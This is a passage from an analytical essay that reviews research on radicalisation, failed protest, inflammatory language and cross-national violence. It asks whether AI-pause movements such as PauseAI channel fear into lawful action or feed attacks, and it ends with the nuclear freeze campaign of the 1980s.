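McCauley and Moskalenko say lone attackers are a possible exception. Some are isolated, troubled people with a grievance and experience of weapons. Others are sociable and even idealistic, and sympathize so strongly with victims that they feel a duty to act. In this "caring-compelled" type, an opinion combined with a strong emotion seems to be enough to lead to violence. A warning about the death of every child on Earth might affect such a person more than any complaint about wages or electricity prices. McCauley and Moskalenko think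 this type is rare, but the alarm argument requires only a few such people.

In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) nevertheless recommend promoting non-violent activism and dealing with grievances without reinforcing extremist narratives. The survey evidence makes that advice reasonable, because most activists aren't radicals, but it doesn't establish that promoting activism reduces violence.

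### When people think protest cannot work

PauseAI can only work as an outlet if people believe lawful action might succeed. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) tested whether people who lack that belief are more willing to use violence. They also compared anger and contempt, which often occur together. Anger tends to be about what someone has done, and an angry person usually still wants the relationship to improve. Contempt is directed at what someone is. It often develops when earlier anger has changed nothing, and a contemptuous person no longer wants to reconcile.

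The first study was a survey of 332 students in the German state of Hessen, which had introduced tuition fees. The students rated statements such as "I think that students can stop the introduction of tuition fees", and said how likely they were to take part in various forms of protest, all of which had already occurred there. The violent ones included attacking the people responsible for the fees and setting fire to their private property, which is very close to what happened at Sam Altman's home.

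Another survey asked 157 Muslim students in India about discrimination and about some Muslim groups' use of violence. The last survey asked 466 British Muslims online about British foreign policy. It also measured political efficacy, including whether respondents felt represented and trusted the government to do the right thing.

The table gives the estimated change in each outcome when a person's efficacy score rises by one point and the other measured influences stay the same. An asterisk marks a result that chance could easily explain. The British result for lawful action is only just statistically significant.

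| Sample | Lawful protest | Illegal but non-violent protest | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students | +0.36 | +0.12* | −0.02 |
| Indian Muslim students | – | – | −0.16* |
| British Muslims | +0.16 | – | −0.06 against military targets; −0.01* against civilians |

The studies measured outcomes on different scales, so only the direction of their results can be compared. In both surveys that asked about lawful protest, people who thought they could make a difference were more willing to take part in it. People with this belief were also less willing to support violence in the German study, and in the British study when the targets were military. The Indian result was in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion. There was no visible link between this belief and support for attacks on civilians, possibly because nearly everyone opposed them.

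The German result for violence is statistically significant but fragile. Nearly all the students gave the lowest possible answer to the questions about arson and assault, so the estimate depends on a few people. The students were surveyed only once, so the order of cause and effect is unclear. Tausch and colleagues accept that people who already favour violence may justify it by calling all other action hopeless.

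Students who were willing to block roads and university buildings tended to be angrier and, if anything, more hopeful that protest would work. In this respect they resembled ordinary demonstrators more than arsonists. If AI protesters are similar, joining a Stop AI blockade would be a sign that someone still believes in protest, and it would be more worrying if that person gave up on the blockades.

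Contempt had the most consistent link with violence, appearing in all three surveys. Anger mainly predicted lawful action, although angrier British Muslims also viewed violence against military targets more favourably. People who felt more contempt were no keener on lawful action, and in India they were less supportive of government policies that would have helped Muslims.

This matters for how campaigners talk about AI executives. The alarm argument is about fear, which none of these surveys measured. A calm description of a terrible danger may do less harm than a milder warning that portrays the people building AI as monsters. PauseAI's rule against personal attacks therefore looks sensible, and Stop AI's talk of "attempted murder" looks like a mistake even if one accepts its estimate of the danger.

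Tausch and colleagues also point out that they didn't ask whether people thought violence itself would work. Someone may regard Muslims or students in general as powerless and still think a small militant group is effective. So campaigners have two beliefs to influence, one about whether lawful action can work and one about whether violence can. PauseAI addresses the first by claiming that a pause is achievable, and Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses the second by arguing that attacks would achieve nothing. The surveys offer some support for PauseAI's approach but didn't test Yudkowsky's.

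### What failure does to protesters

An experiment can separate cause from effect by randomly assigning who experiences failure. Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics*, combined nine such experiments with 1,663 participants, who already held a view on abortion, immigration, same-sex marriage or gas mining. Each participant read a description of a protest they had supposedly joined, which had used either conventional or radical tactics and had either succeeded or failed.

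People who read that their protest had failed expressed stronger intentions to take radical action. Failure also made them less happy to belong to the movement, but more likely to say that it should redouble its efforts. Participants whose conventional protest had failed came up with more new ideas for persuading their local government. Winnifred Louis explains in *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters* (Dolan, 2022) that some activists go home after a failure, some try harder, and some change tactics.

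Louis calls the effect on radical intentions small and says it varied a good deal between causes. Psychologists usually call a difference small when it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person from the failure group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if failure had no effect.

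The radical acts were also fairly mild. Dolan's example, "I intend to join protests chaining myself to farming equipment", is civil disobedience. The experiments are therefore good evidence that failed protest could move someone from PauseAI's methods towards Stop AI's, but much weaker evidence on whether it could lead someone to throw a firebomb.

These studies compare people whose protest failed with people whose protest succeeded. They don't test PauseAI's main claim either, which is about how people who joined a protest differ from people who were equally afraid but had none to join. A failed campaign might leave someone more radical than a successful one would, but still less radical than having no campaign to join would.

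Critics could also use the results to argue that a movement that promises success and then fails may do harm that a more modest one would avoid. Louis suspects, but has not established, that the effect of failure depends partly on what protesters expected, whom they blame and what their group considers acceptable. Organisers have some control over all three. If they predict extinction by a particular year, they also set a deadline for their own campaign, and every year without a treaty looks like a defeat. A group that expects a long struggle can count a bigger march or a sympathetic senator as progress.

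Real defeats produce a similar mix of responses. In *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement*, a team led by Morgana Lizzio-Wilson reports surveys of Australians from before and after the country's 2017 debate on same-sex marriage. Supporters, who won, became more united. The paper sorts the 419 opponents in its sample into four groups, ranging from people who accepted the result and gave up to people who renewed their commitment. The opponents who looked for new strategies were the most inclined to justify radical action, and they tended to have more confidence in their side's power.

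That conflicts with the simplest reading of the German and British surveys, which is that people favour violence because they feel powerless. Perhaps people who think their whole cause is hopeless mostly leave the movement, while those who think it could win with better methods become impatient. Sam Kirchner's reported complaint that Stop AI was too slow sounds more like impatience. If this is right, telling activists that they are strong could backfire unless they also see lawful tactics making progress.

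Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, used a computer simulation to explore what happens when failure is repeated. It contained 1,000 artificial protesters, and each of its 10,000 rounds worked as follows:

1. The authorities signal to everyone that the latest protest has succeeded or failed.
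2. After a failure, some protesters decide that it was really a kind of success, for example because the movement grew. Those most committed to the cause are the most likely to do this.
3. Protesters compare views with their contacts, and some change their minds if enough of the contacts see a success.
4. Each protester becomes more or less committed, and then decides whether to act next time and whether to use conventional or radical tactics.

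The researchers took the rules for the last step from the experiments on failure. They then compared authorities who usually concede with authorities who rarely do.

| State of the movement at the end | Protests fail 20% of the time, and people easily see failures as successes | Protests fail 80% of the time, and people rarely see failures as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 48% inactive, favouring conventional tactics | 79% inactive, favouring radical tactics |
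| Others | 31% active and switching tactics, 14% active and conventional | 14% active and conventional |

Thomas and colleagues varied the chance of failure and how easily each protester could see a failure as a success, and active radicals never made up more than 4 percent of the population. Repeated failure mostly led protesters to drop out. But the dropouts, whom the researchers compare to dry tinder, would have chosen radical tactics if something had brought them back.

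People who dropped out would no longer hear from organisers or moderators. In the model introduced earlier, failure would lower m, the share of dangerous people the movement reaches, just as more of them became disillusioned. A peaceful movement might therefore reduce violence while it is growing but lose much of that effect if it collapses, even if no remaining member becomes more extreme.

The simulation's figures aren't forecasts, because "radical" includes civil disobedience and the rules assume that a reaction to one imagined failure can be repeated thousands of times. Four percent of a real movement would also be an enormous number of attackers. The more useful finding is that mass disillusionment required both frequent failure and protesters who couldn't see any good in it. When protesters could easily find some success in a defeat, most remained conventional even though the authorities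 kept refusing their demands. So a movement's friendships and meetings could matter as much as its victories, though the tens of thousands who only signed up online may have few contacts to compare views with.

A group's rules may also have less influence on people who have begun to reject them. In an experiment, *Committed dissidents* (2011) asked 175 participants to imagine taking different kinds of action. Those who imagined radical action that their wider group would disapprove of then felt less attached to the group, partly because they saw its other members as insufficiently committed. Once someone in PauseAI begins to imagine violence, the organisation's disapproval might persuade him that other members aren't serious. A private conversation with a friend could partly avoid this, because it needn't make him feel he has to choose between the group and the cause.

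### Letting off steam

There is only poor evidence that a march works as an "outlet" in the common sense of letting off steam, where a frightened and angry person shouts for two hours and comes home calmer. Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman's 2024 paper *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* combined 154 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression, while activities that excite it, such as hitting a punchbag or jogging, made almost no difference on average.

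The people in those studies were not marching for a treaty, and a march also involves friends and a purpose. But research on protest itself gives little reason to expect people to come home less angry. *Emotional Consequences of Collective Action Participation* (2011) found that people's feelings towards the opposing group do more to keep protest going than their feelings about themselves. If a rally left everybody less angry, fewer of them would probably come to the next one.

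PauseAI's statement on the April attack presents lobbying as something closer to an alternative to violence, which people choose because it might succeed and their friends are doing it. This argument doesn't depend on protest relieving anger. In the surveys by Tausch and colleagues, anger was mostly associated with lawful action, so a movement could keep its members both angry and peaceful. The risk of violence would rise if their anger turned into contempt, or if they stopped believing that lobbying might succeed.

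If venting reduced violence, any noisy event would help, even a hopeless one. If people instead need an effective alternative to violence, an organiser would do better to arrange a meeting with a legislator, and a government that ignored every petition would make protest less effective at preventing violence, however many marches it allowed.

Company and purpose might also make fear easier to bear. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American students for *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022). Students whose climate anxiety interfered with their thinking and emotions tended to have more symptoms of depression. The link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with others, but not among those who only took individual steps such as recycling.

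This is encouraging for a movement that values companionship, and it suggests that signing a petition alone may not do much good. But the students answered only once, so the link may partly reflect depression sapping the energy people need to campaign. Most depressed people are also not dangerous, and relieving a symptom common among lone attackers would not necessarily prevent an attack.

### Frightening and aggressive language

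Nathan Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014) is the best-known experimental work on whether political language can increase support for violence. In three experiments, Americans read political messages that differed in a few words. One version used mildly violent metaphors, such as promises to "fight" for something, and the other used neutral language. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities but had little effect on people with ordinary personalities.

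Such a pattern would be easy to miss. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 are aggressive, and that 10 percent of them and 2 percent of the others support violence, which makes 24 supporters. If violent metaphors doubled support among the aggressive people but didn't change it among the others, there would be 29. Overall support would rise from 2.4 to 2.9 percent, and in most surveys researchers couldn't distinguish that from chance.

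The result supports Nirit Weiss-Blatt's general point that a message can be harmless to most listeners and harmful to a few. But Kalmoe tested combat metaphors of the kind in "we will fight for a fairer tax system", not frightening claims such as "AI may kill everyone", so the result doesn't show that warnings of extinction are harmful. Politicians of every party use combat metaphors daily, and aggressive people hear far more of them from politicians than from PauseAI. Still, campaigners could easily avoid talk of war and enemies, and the experiments give them a reason to do so.

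Research on thoughts of death is closer to the subject of extinction. According to terror management theory, people cope with the fear of dying by committing to a group that will outlive them, so reminders of death should make them defend that group more fiercely. McCauley and Moskalenko summarise experiments in which such reminders increased Iranian students' support for martyrdom missions against the United States and American conservatives' support for extreme military measures against terrorists, including the use of atomic weapons.

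Critics could reasonably argue that a movement which constantly talks about everyone's death keeps its followers thinking about death. But the Iranians and Americans were thinking about a conflict between nations that already involved killing. The theory predicts stronger commitment to whatever a person's group values, and PauseAI's values include non-violence, so its members might become more determined to avoid violence. Someone who absorbed the warning without joining the group would not have that protection. In an extinction the group would die too, which removes the comfort that, according to the theory, people are looking for, so it is hard to say what the theory predicts in that case.

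Neither line of research tests the whole alarm argument. To do so, researchers could randomly assign people to read a calm account of the risk from AI, a terrifying one or an unrelated text, and then measure fear, contempt, belief in lawful action and support for violence. They could add a clear plea for non-violence to half of the texts to see whether it makes any difference. The study would have to be large enough to look separately at people with aggressive personalities or severe anxiety. It would also raise an ethical problem, because critics say that frightening those people is dangerous.

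### From answers to attacks

Changing people's intentions changes their behaviour by a smaller amount. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that had shifted people's intentions, and found that a shift of 0.66 standard deviations in intentions led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. If the small effect of failed protest shrank in the same proportion, its effect on behaviour would be about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect on violence may be even smaller, because violence is illegal, dangerous and repugnant to most people.

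Surveys are also unlikely to include an attacker, because their samples are too small. In the invented example used earlier, one very frightened person in 50,000 attacks somebody in a year, so a survey of 1,000 such people would have a 2 percent chance of including a future attacker. A finding that holds for most respondents might not hold for an attacker, particularly one who is psychotic or has stopped talking to other people.

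The studies described here concerned fees, foreign policy, abortion and other causes, and none asked about AI. Polls that ask about both AI and violence can mislead in the critics' favour, because careless answers can make fear of AI and support for violence look linked when they are not. Suppose 1,900 of a poll's 2,000 respondents answer carefully. Of these, 10 percent are very frightened of AI, and 1 percent of both the very frightened and the rest support attacks on AI companies. The other 100 tick boxes at random, so half appear very frightened and half appear to support attacks.

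| | Appear very frightened | Appear less frightened |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 240 | 1,760 |
| Apparent supporters of attacks | about 27 | about 42 |
| Share | 11% | 2.4% |

Careless answers could make frightened people seem nearly five times as likely to support violence, even if fear made no difference among people who answered carefully. Pollsters can reduce this problem by including questions that catch inattentive people, and by asking about specific acts, such as setting fire to an executive's house, instead of "violence" in general. They would also need to ask whether respondents have ever joined a campaign, because even a real link between fear and support for violence would not show whether taking part in peaceful protest weakens or strengthens that link.

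## Statistical comparisons across countries and years

Statistical comparisons count attacks that happened, so they don't rely on what people tell researchers, which may differ from what they do. They can test fairly directly whether lawful politics replaces violence, but nearly all concern terrorism in general or attacks on immigrants.

Researchers have long made opposite predictions about how democratic freedoms affect terrorism. Chenoweth (2006) explains that people in a democracy can express their grievances, which should lead them to non-violent methods, but that freedom of movement and association also makes it easier for terrorist groups to take root. *Freedom of Expression and Terror* (2020) describes the same disagreement about free speech, which may give unhappy citizens a peaceful outlet or help terrorists to recruit.

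### How anger can mislead a comparison

If protest replaces violence, a town that holds protests should have fewer attacks than it would have had without the protests. Nobody can observe the same town both ways, so researchers compare it with other towns, or with itself at other times. These comparisons can mislead, because whatever made people protest may also make some of them violent.

Suppose there are 100 angry towns and 100 calm ones. Without protests, 20% of the angry towns and 2% of the calm ones would have an attack in a given year. Suppose also that a protest halves a town's risk, and that 80 of the angry towns hold one while none of the calm towns do.

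| Towns | Number | Chance of an attack | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, with a protest | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Angry, no protest | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Calm, no protest | 100 | 2% | 2 |

In a hypothetical example, protest halves a town's risk of an attack, but anger causes both protests and attacks. Because the protests happen in angrier towns, the towns with protests still have an attack rate of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent in the 120 towns without them. A researcher who compared only these rates would wrongly conclude that protest doubles the risk.

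A dispute about Donald Trump's 2016 campaign shows how large such an error might be. In *The Trump Effect*, Feinberg, Branton and Martinez-Ebers linked his rallies to a 226 percent increase in reported hate incidents in the counties that hosted them. Lilley and Wheaton pointed out that politicians hold rallies in populous counties, which have more crimes of every kind. Reason's *No, Trump Rallies Didn't Increase Hate Crimes by 226 Percent* reports that the effect became indistinguishable from zero after a simple adjustment for population. The original researchers told Fox News that their own adjustment still left an increase of 118 percent, and the critics replied that this adjustment was done incorrectly. Adjusting for anger would be harder, because anger is harder to measure than population.

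Researchers have better methods than trying to measure anger. They can compare each town with itself over time, which removes the effect of any difference between towns that doesn't change. They can also use something nearly random, such as the weather or a very narrow election result, that affects political activity but has no other connection with violence.

### Radical-right parties and violence

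The best-known evidence that lawful politics can replace violence is Koopmans (1996), *Explaining the Rise of Racist and Extreme-Right Violence in Western-Europe*. Koopmans compared eight countries during the wave of racist violence that began in the late 1980s: Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway. He found little evidence that immigration and social marginality explained where violence was worst. Violence tended to be lower where extreme-right parties were stronger. One explanation is that people with extreme views had less reason to use violence if they could vote for a party that might win.

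But Koopmans also found a link between violence in Germany and the political debate about asylum law. Such a debate might make attacks seem more legitimate by presenting immigrants as a threat. His work therefore offers some support for both the outlet argument and a version of the alarm argument.

Eight countries is a very small sample, and Ravndal (2017) criticises Koopmans for comparing counts with different sources and definitions of violence. Ravndal's own analysis, later published as *Explaining right wing terrorism and violence*, uses a new dataset of 578 serious incidents, 190 of them deadly, in 18 West European countries from 1990 to 2015. Using qualitative comparative analysis, he scored each country on the extent of its right-wing violence and on six possible causes, then looked for combinations of causes that the violent countries shared and the calmer ones lacked.

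Ravndal found two such combinations:

- Sweden, Germany and Britain had high immigration or diversity, weak radical-right parties, and strong public repression of radical-right groups and opinions.
- Italy, Spain and Greece had economic hardship, a legacy of authoritarian rule, and militant left-wing groups for the far right to fight.

He concludes that grievances and political opportunities work together, and that severe violence also needs a highly polarised conflict between the far right and its enemies. The combinations scored 0.88 for consistency, where 1 would mean no exceptions. The main exception is the Netherlands, which fits the northern pattern but had little violence.

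Party strength alone explains less than this suggests. By Ravndal's scores, five of the 11 countries with weak radical-right parties had extensive violence, compared with one of the seven with strong parties. If party strength made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five. France and Belgium are more interesting because both had diversity, repression and a strong party but relatively little violence, as the outlet argument predicts. However, they are only two countries.

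Ravndal also based the scores partly on his own judgement, and his attempts at conventional statistical models gave conflicting results. Since he gave each country one score for the whole period, the analysis can't show whether repression came before the violence or after it. A government may repress the far right because violence is already high. openDemocracy's *In western Europe, right wing terrorism is on the rise* uses the same dataset but looks at change over time, and reports that violence rose as right-wing populist parties became more popular.

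Strong radical-right parties also did not stop every lone attacker. Austria had one of the strongest in Western Europe, yet one man, Franz Fuchs, carried out all 23 attacks recorded in the country. Norway, where Breivik attacked, also had a strong party. Even if parties draw many angry people away from street violence, they may have little effect on a person who plans alone.

### Marches, mayors and attacks on migrants

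PEGIDA, an anti-Islam movement founded in Dresden in 2014, marched through German towns on Monday evenings. *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) uses the weather to study the marches' effect on hate crimes. Organisers had to register marches in advance, so rain could keep people at home but didn't change whether a march took place. The study covers 475 marches and more than 9,000 hate crimes, mostly assaults on refugees and arson at their housing, across about 10,000 municipalities from 2015 to 2019.

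A day counted as pleasant if the afternoon was between 0 and 20 degrees Celsius and had no heavy rain. In simplified form, the calculation is:

**Effect = (A − B) − (C − D)**

A is the chance of at least one hate crime in the six days after a march on a pleasant day, and B is the same chance after a march on an unpleasant day. C and D are the corresponding chances in weeks without a march. Subtracting C − D removes any direct effect of the weather, which was close to zero. The full model also allows for lasting differences between towns and for events that affected all of Germany in a given week.

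In *When Far-Right Protests Get More Attention, Hate Crimes Rise*, Casanueva-Artís finds that pleasant weather raised turnout at far-right marches by 47 percent and newspaper coverage by 34 percent. It also raised the chance of a hate crime by 8.6 percentage points, a large effect given that the towns that hosted marches had at least one hate crime in about 9 percent of all weeks. The increase came mainly from people acting alone and from offenders with a known extremist or criminal record. Casanueva-Artís suggests that a big march makes extremist views look more acceptable and emboldens people who were already prone to violence.

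The marches also increased hate crimes in towns without a march if many local people had been sharing PEGIDA posts from a town that had one. Once Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís accounted for these online ties, being near a march made no clear difference. Newspaper coverage of PEGIDA was associated with slightly more hate crimes elsewhere, and coverage of counter-protests with slightly fewer.

This is the strongest local evidence that protest and violence can rise together. But it compares well-attended marches with poorly attended ones, whereas the outlet argument is about the difference between a country with a movement and one without. In towns that hosted at least one march, a march on an unpleasant day had no clear link with hate crimes. A separate analysis, which treats Islamist attacks outside Germany as a trigger for marches, suggests that holding a march at all increases violence.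 This analysis is less convincing because an attack abroad could provoke hate crimes without any march.

Studies of elected office disagree. *Do far-right mayors increase the probability of hate-crimes?* (Romarri, 2020) compares Italian towns where a far-right candidate narrowly won or lost a municipal election between 2008 and 2018. These towns should otherwise be similar. A far-right mayor raised the chance of a hate crime by about five percentage points, with the strongest effect early in the mayor's term. The main weakness is the data, which came from a campaigning organisation because Italy had no official dataset. The effect was concentrated in towns with more internet access, where incidents may also be easier to discover.

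In a master's thesis, Ruiter used a similar design in Germany and found the opposite. Municipalities where the NPD, a neo-Nazi party, had won representation had fewer violent attacks on refugees than those where it hadn't. A single thesis can't settle the matter, but the Italian result may not hold for every far-right party or every kind of office.

Electoral success doesn't necessarily reduce demonstrations. The science news service idw describes a German study of state elections in which the far-right party AfD did better than the polls had predicted. Afterward, far-right demonstrations became about 30 percent more likely in the parts of the state where the party was relatively weak, and stayed more frequent for about a year.

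### Voting, free speech and terrorism

Democracy has several parts that may affect terrorism differently. Li (2005), in *Does Democracy Promote or Reduce Transnational Terrorist Incidents?*, estimated how each part affected the number of transnational terrorist incidents, controlling for the others, in about 119 countries between 1975 and 1997. An incident is transnational if its attackers, victims or targets involve more than one country.

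Incidents were less common in countries with more democratic participation, such as voting, and in those with proportional representation, which gives small parties seats roughly in line with their votes. They were more common where governments faced tighter constraints, for example from courts and legislatures. After Li took those constraints into account, a free press had no clear effect of its own. This pattern suggests that giving people a share in decisions prevents more violence than letting them complain freely.

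Transnational incidents are a poor test of that idea, though. An attacker from abroad usually has no vote in the country he attacks, so giving its citizens more say offers him no alternative to violence. That country's foreign policy may matter more to him, a possibility Savun and Phillips explore in *Democracy, Foreign Policy, Terrorism*. Free countries may also seem to have more terrorism simply because their newspapers can report it.

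The relationship may not be linear either. *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie, 2005) found that countries with an intermediate level of political rights had a higher risk of terrorism than very free or very authoritarian ones. Abadie suggests that a transition to democracy may temporarily increase terrorism, as in Spain and Russia. Perhaps people become more frustrated when a government invites them to take part but still ignores them. Unstable governments may also be worse at stopping attacks.

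### When mass campaigns turn to terrorism

Long campaigns may be more dangerous than short ones. *Going underground* (Belgioioso 2018) covers 189 mass campaigns between 1948 and 2006, including civil wars and non-violent resistance. It counts a campaign as having turned to terrorism if participants who shared its broad goals carried out at least three attacks in a year on civilians or other non-combatants. That happened in 14 of 96 non-violent campaigns (15 percent) and 46 of 114 violent ones (40 percent).

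Belgioioso estimated the chance that terrorism would begin in a given year, allowing for the size of the campaign, state repression, the type of government and other influences. Each additional year of campaigning raised that chance by 3 percent, and each new organisation that emerged from the campaign by almost 15 percent. Severe repression was also associated with more terrorism, but the number of participants made no clear difference.

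She thinks leaders turn to terrorism to keep their followers committed, because they expect them to lose heart when mass protest keeps failing. This would fit the experiments on failed protest. She also thinks that new groups compete for members and attention, and that small groups find terrorism easier to organise than a mass march. Belgioioso and Thurber (2023), in *From doctrine to detonation*, argue that this competition is fiercer when a campaign contains many ideologies and when those ideologies don't accept pluralism.

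However, Belgioioso had no direct measure of frustration or of leaders' expectations, so the link with time could have another cause. The hardest disputes tend to last longest, and might produce terrorism whatever the leaders expected. She found no significant difference between civil wars and non-violent campaigns in how time and new organisations affected the risk, but 14 cases are too few to rule out a difference. Most importantly, every case in her data had a mass campaign, so the study can show which campaigns were more likely to turn to terrorism, but not whether the same countries would have had more terrorism without a campaign.

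### Why the findings clash

| Study | Political activity | Violence where there was more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmans | Votes for extreme-right parties | Lower |
| Ravndal | Votes for radical-right parties, in some combinations | Lower |
| Ruiter | Local representation for a neo-Nazi party | Lower |
| Li | Democratic participation | Lower |
| Romarri | Far-right mayors | Higher |
| Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís | Size and visibility of far-right marches | Higher |
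| Belgioioso | Length of a mass campaign | Higher |

Part of the disagreement may arise because the same event can prompt both mobilisation and violence. In August 2018 refugees were accused of killing a man at a festival in Chemnitz, in eastern Germany. The Journal of Politics' *Triggers of Hate* recounts that the radical right mobilised the same day and that many attacks on ethnic minorities followed. In a simple comparison, the mobilisation would appear to have caused those attacks, although some of the attackers may have been reacting to the killing. According to the blog post, reports of crimes by immigrants can trigger hate crimes against people who had no part in the reported crimes.

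Shared anger should make violence and votes for radical parties rise together, so it can't easily explain why Koopmans found less violence where those parties were strong, though some other difference between the countries might. It also can't easily explain the PEGIDA results, because rain on a Monday afternoon is unrelated to how angry a town is.

The results may also differ because some outlets give people influence while others only let them voice anger. A party with seats in parliament can change asylum law, and its voters may decide that violence is unnecessary or would hurt their chances. A march shows people how many others share their anger, but gives them little power to do anything about it. This would explain why, in Li's results, voting seems to reduce violence but press freedom doesn't. Similarly, Karapin argues from his research on anti-minority riots in Germany that conflicts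 were more likely to become riots when local conditions steered people away from non-violent action.

The Italian mayors don't fit this explanation well, because they won office and hate crimes still rose. Perhaps, because a mayor has little control over immigration, hostile people learned from the victory that their neighbours agreed with them but didn't get the policy they wanted. The party's message may matter too. *It's Not About Success. It's About the Message* (Ackerman, 2023), an undergraduate study of European Union countries, found no link between far-right parties' electoral success and ethnic violence, but it did find more hate crimes where those parties took a harder line on immigration.

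The evidence best fits the idea that real influence over policy can reduce violence, while a show of strength that changes nothing can encourage people who already want to attack. No study has tested both parts together.

### From parties to a small movement

These results are hard to apply to PauseAI. Ravndal counted a radical-right party as strong only if it won at least 10 percent of the national vote, and tens of thousands of sign-ups in Britain represent far less support than that. People who fear AI can also vote whether or not a pause group exists, so the movement can't be credited with the benefits of elections. PauseAI could still make lawful politics more useful to them by bringing their concerns to legislators.

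The PEGIDA study is the most troubling for the movement's defenders, because it links publicity to attacks by people acting alone. It suggests that s, the earlier model's term for a movement's effect on frightened people it doesn't reach, can be greater than 1. But PEGIDA taught its audience to resent a particular group of people, and the attackers chose their victims from that group, whereas PauseAI warns about a technology and forbids personal attacks. Known extremists also committed much of the extra violence after PEGIDA marches, and Germany had far more of them than there are people with a record of attacking AI companies. Stop AI's language about "attempted murder" is closer to PEGIDA's in that it gives the audience someone to blame.

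Some evidence also suggests that sympathisers matter less than critics fear. Christopher Hewitt's study of more than 3,000 terrorist attacks in the United States, cited by Ravndal, found that terrorism rose with the number of active militants but not with the number of unorganised sympathisers. If fear of AI follows the same pattern, frightening another 100,000 people would matter less than the formation of one small militant group. Lone attackers are an exception because they need no group.

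Belgioioso's findings are relevant to such groups, though the campaigns she studied were much larger and mostly sought to overthrow a government, win independence or end an occupation. Each involved at least 1,000 people in sustained action, while PauseAI's largest rally only just reached that number. But the groups opposing AI have multiplied, and some already differ mainly in how drastic the tactics are that they will accept. Belgioioso's findings on competition suggest that the danger would grow if these groups began to compete for attention through increasingly drastic tactics.

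Researchers can't yet repeat the PEGIDA study for AI, because it relied on thousands of hate crimes and there have been only a handful of attacks on AI companies. They could instead compare the number of threats companies receive after well-attended marches and after marches that rain kept small. This would require the companies to share their records and PauseAI to choose its dates without looking at the forecast.

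## The movements against nuclear weapons and climate change

Much of that statistical evidence concerns far-right movements, which told their followers that other people were the threat. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change are more like PauseAI, because they warned millions of people of a catastrophe and asked governments to prevent it. If such warnings regularly drove people to violence, there should have been many attacks in the early 1980s by people afraid of nuclear war.

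### Fear of nuclear war

Nearly a year into Ronald Reagan's presidency, 63 percent of Americans saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere within five years, according to TIME's *America's Fretful Mood*. At the end of 1983, Gallup found that 52 percent put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or higher. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) cites that poll and uses later surveys to show that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to save money. Critics of the pause movement worry about a more dangerous version of this effect, in which people who expect the world to end stop caring about the consequences of their actions.

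*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. In one, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and in national polls some 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it beyond telling pollsters that they favoured an arms freeze.

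Activists, by contrast, thought about nuclear war often and pictured it in detail. In some studies they were more worried than other people but less hopeless. They believed that citizens could prevent a war, and their friends and families supported them. According to the outlet argument, people in a peaceful movement would have this same combination of fear, hope and support. But the surveys can't show whether campaigning made people hopeful or hopeful people took up campaigning.

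In November 1983 a television drama about a nuclear attack, *The Day After*, frightened much of the country. Fiske reports that some viewers felt more worried afterwards, and that people felt more hopeless whether or not they had watched it, probably because of huge publicity. The extra attention faded after several weeks. Hardly anyone changed their mind about arms policy, but some people rang an anti-nuclear phone line or contacted a campaign group, mostly for information. Fiske explains that drawing attention to an issue strengthens whatever response a person already tends towards. For most people that response was harmless, but the same process could make someone who already leaned towards violence more dangerous.

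### The nuclear freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1979 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how carefully the organisers kept the campaign respectable. They turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and put their headquarters in St Louis. Volunteers took freeze resolutions to town meetings, churches, unions and city councils, and by mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts.

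On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York against nuclear weapons. The campaign for a nuclear freeze collected more than 2.3 million signatures, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. Reagan blamed "foreign agents", though the FBI found no evidence of them. But he had already begun saying that a nuclear war could not be won, and had told protesters "I'm with you". Supporters could therefore see that lawful action was having an effect, something PauseAI's members can rarely see.

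Even the most radical activists close to the campaign were pacifists. In 1980 the former priest Philip Berrigan and seven others hammered on missile nose cones at a factory in Pennsylvania, waited for the police to arrest them, and accepted prison for the damage.

The freeze movement then shrank. Reagan won re-election in 1984 without agreeing to a freeze, and the media lost interest. Only 60,000 people demonstrated in New York during another United Nations disarmament session in 1988, according to the International Disarmament Institute. The simulation by Thomas and colleagues suggests that a failing movement can leave many disillusioned people who might return to more radical tactics, but no wave of anti-nuclear violence followed. Former marchers had less reason to despair than AI campaigners might have after a defeat. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* notes that support for higher military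 spending fell from 61 to 16 percent between 1981 and 1985. The superpowers later signed arms treaties, and by 1989 only 29 percent of Americans still thought a world war was at least as likely as not.

### Norman Mayer

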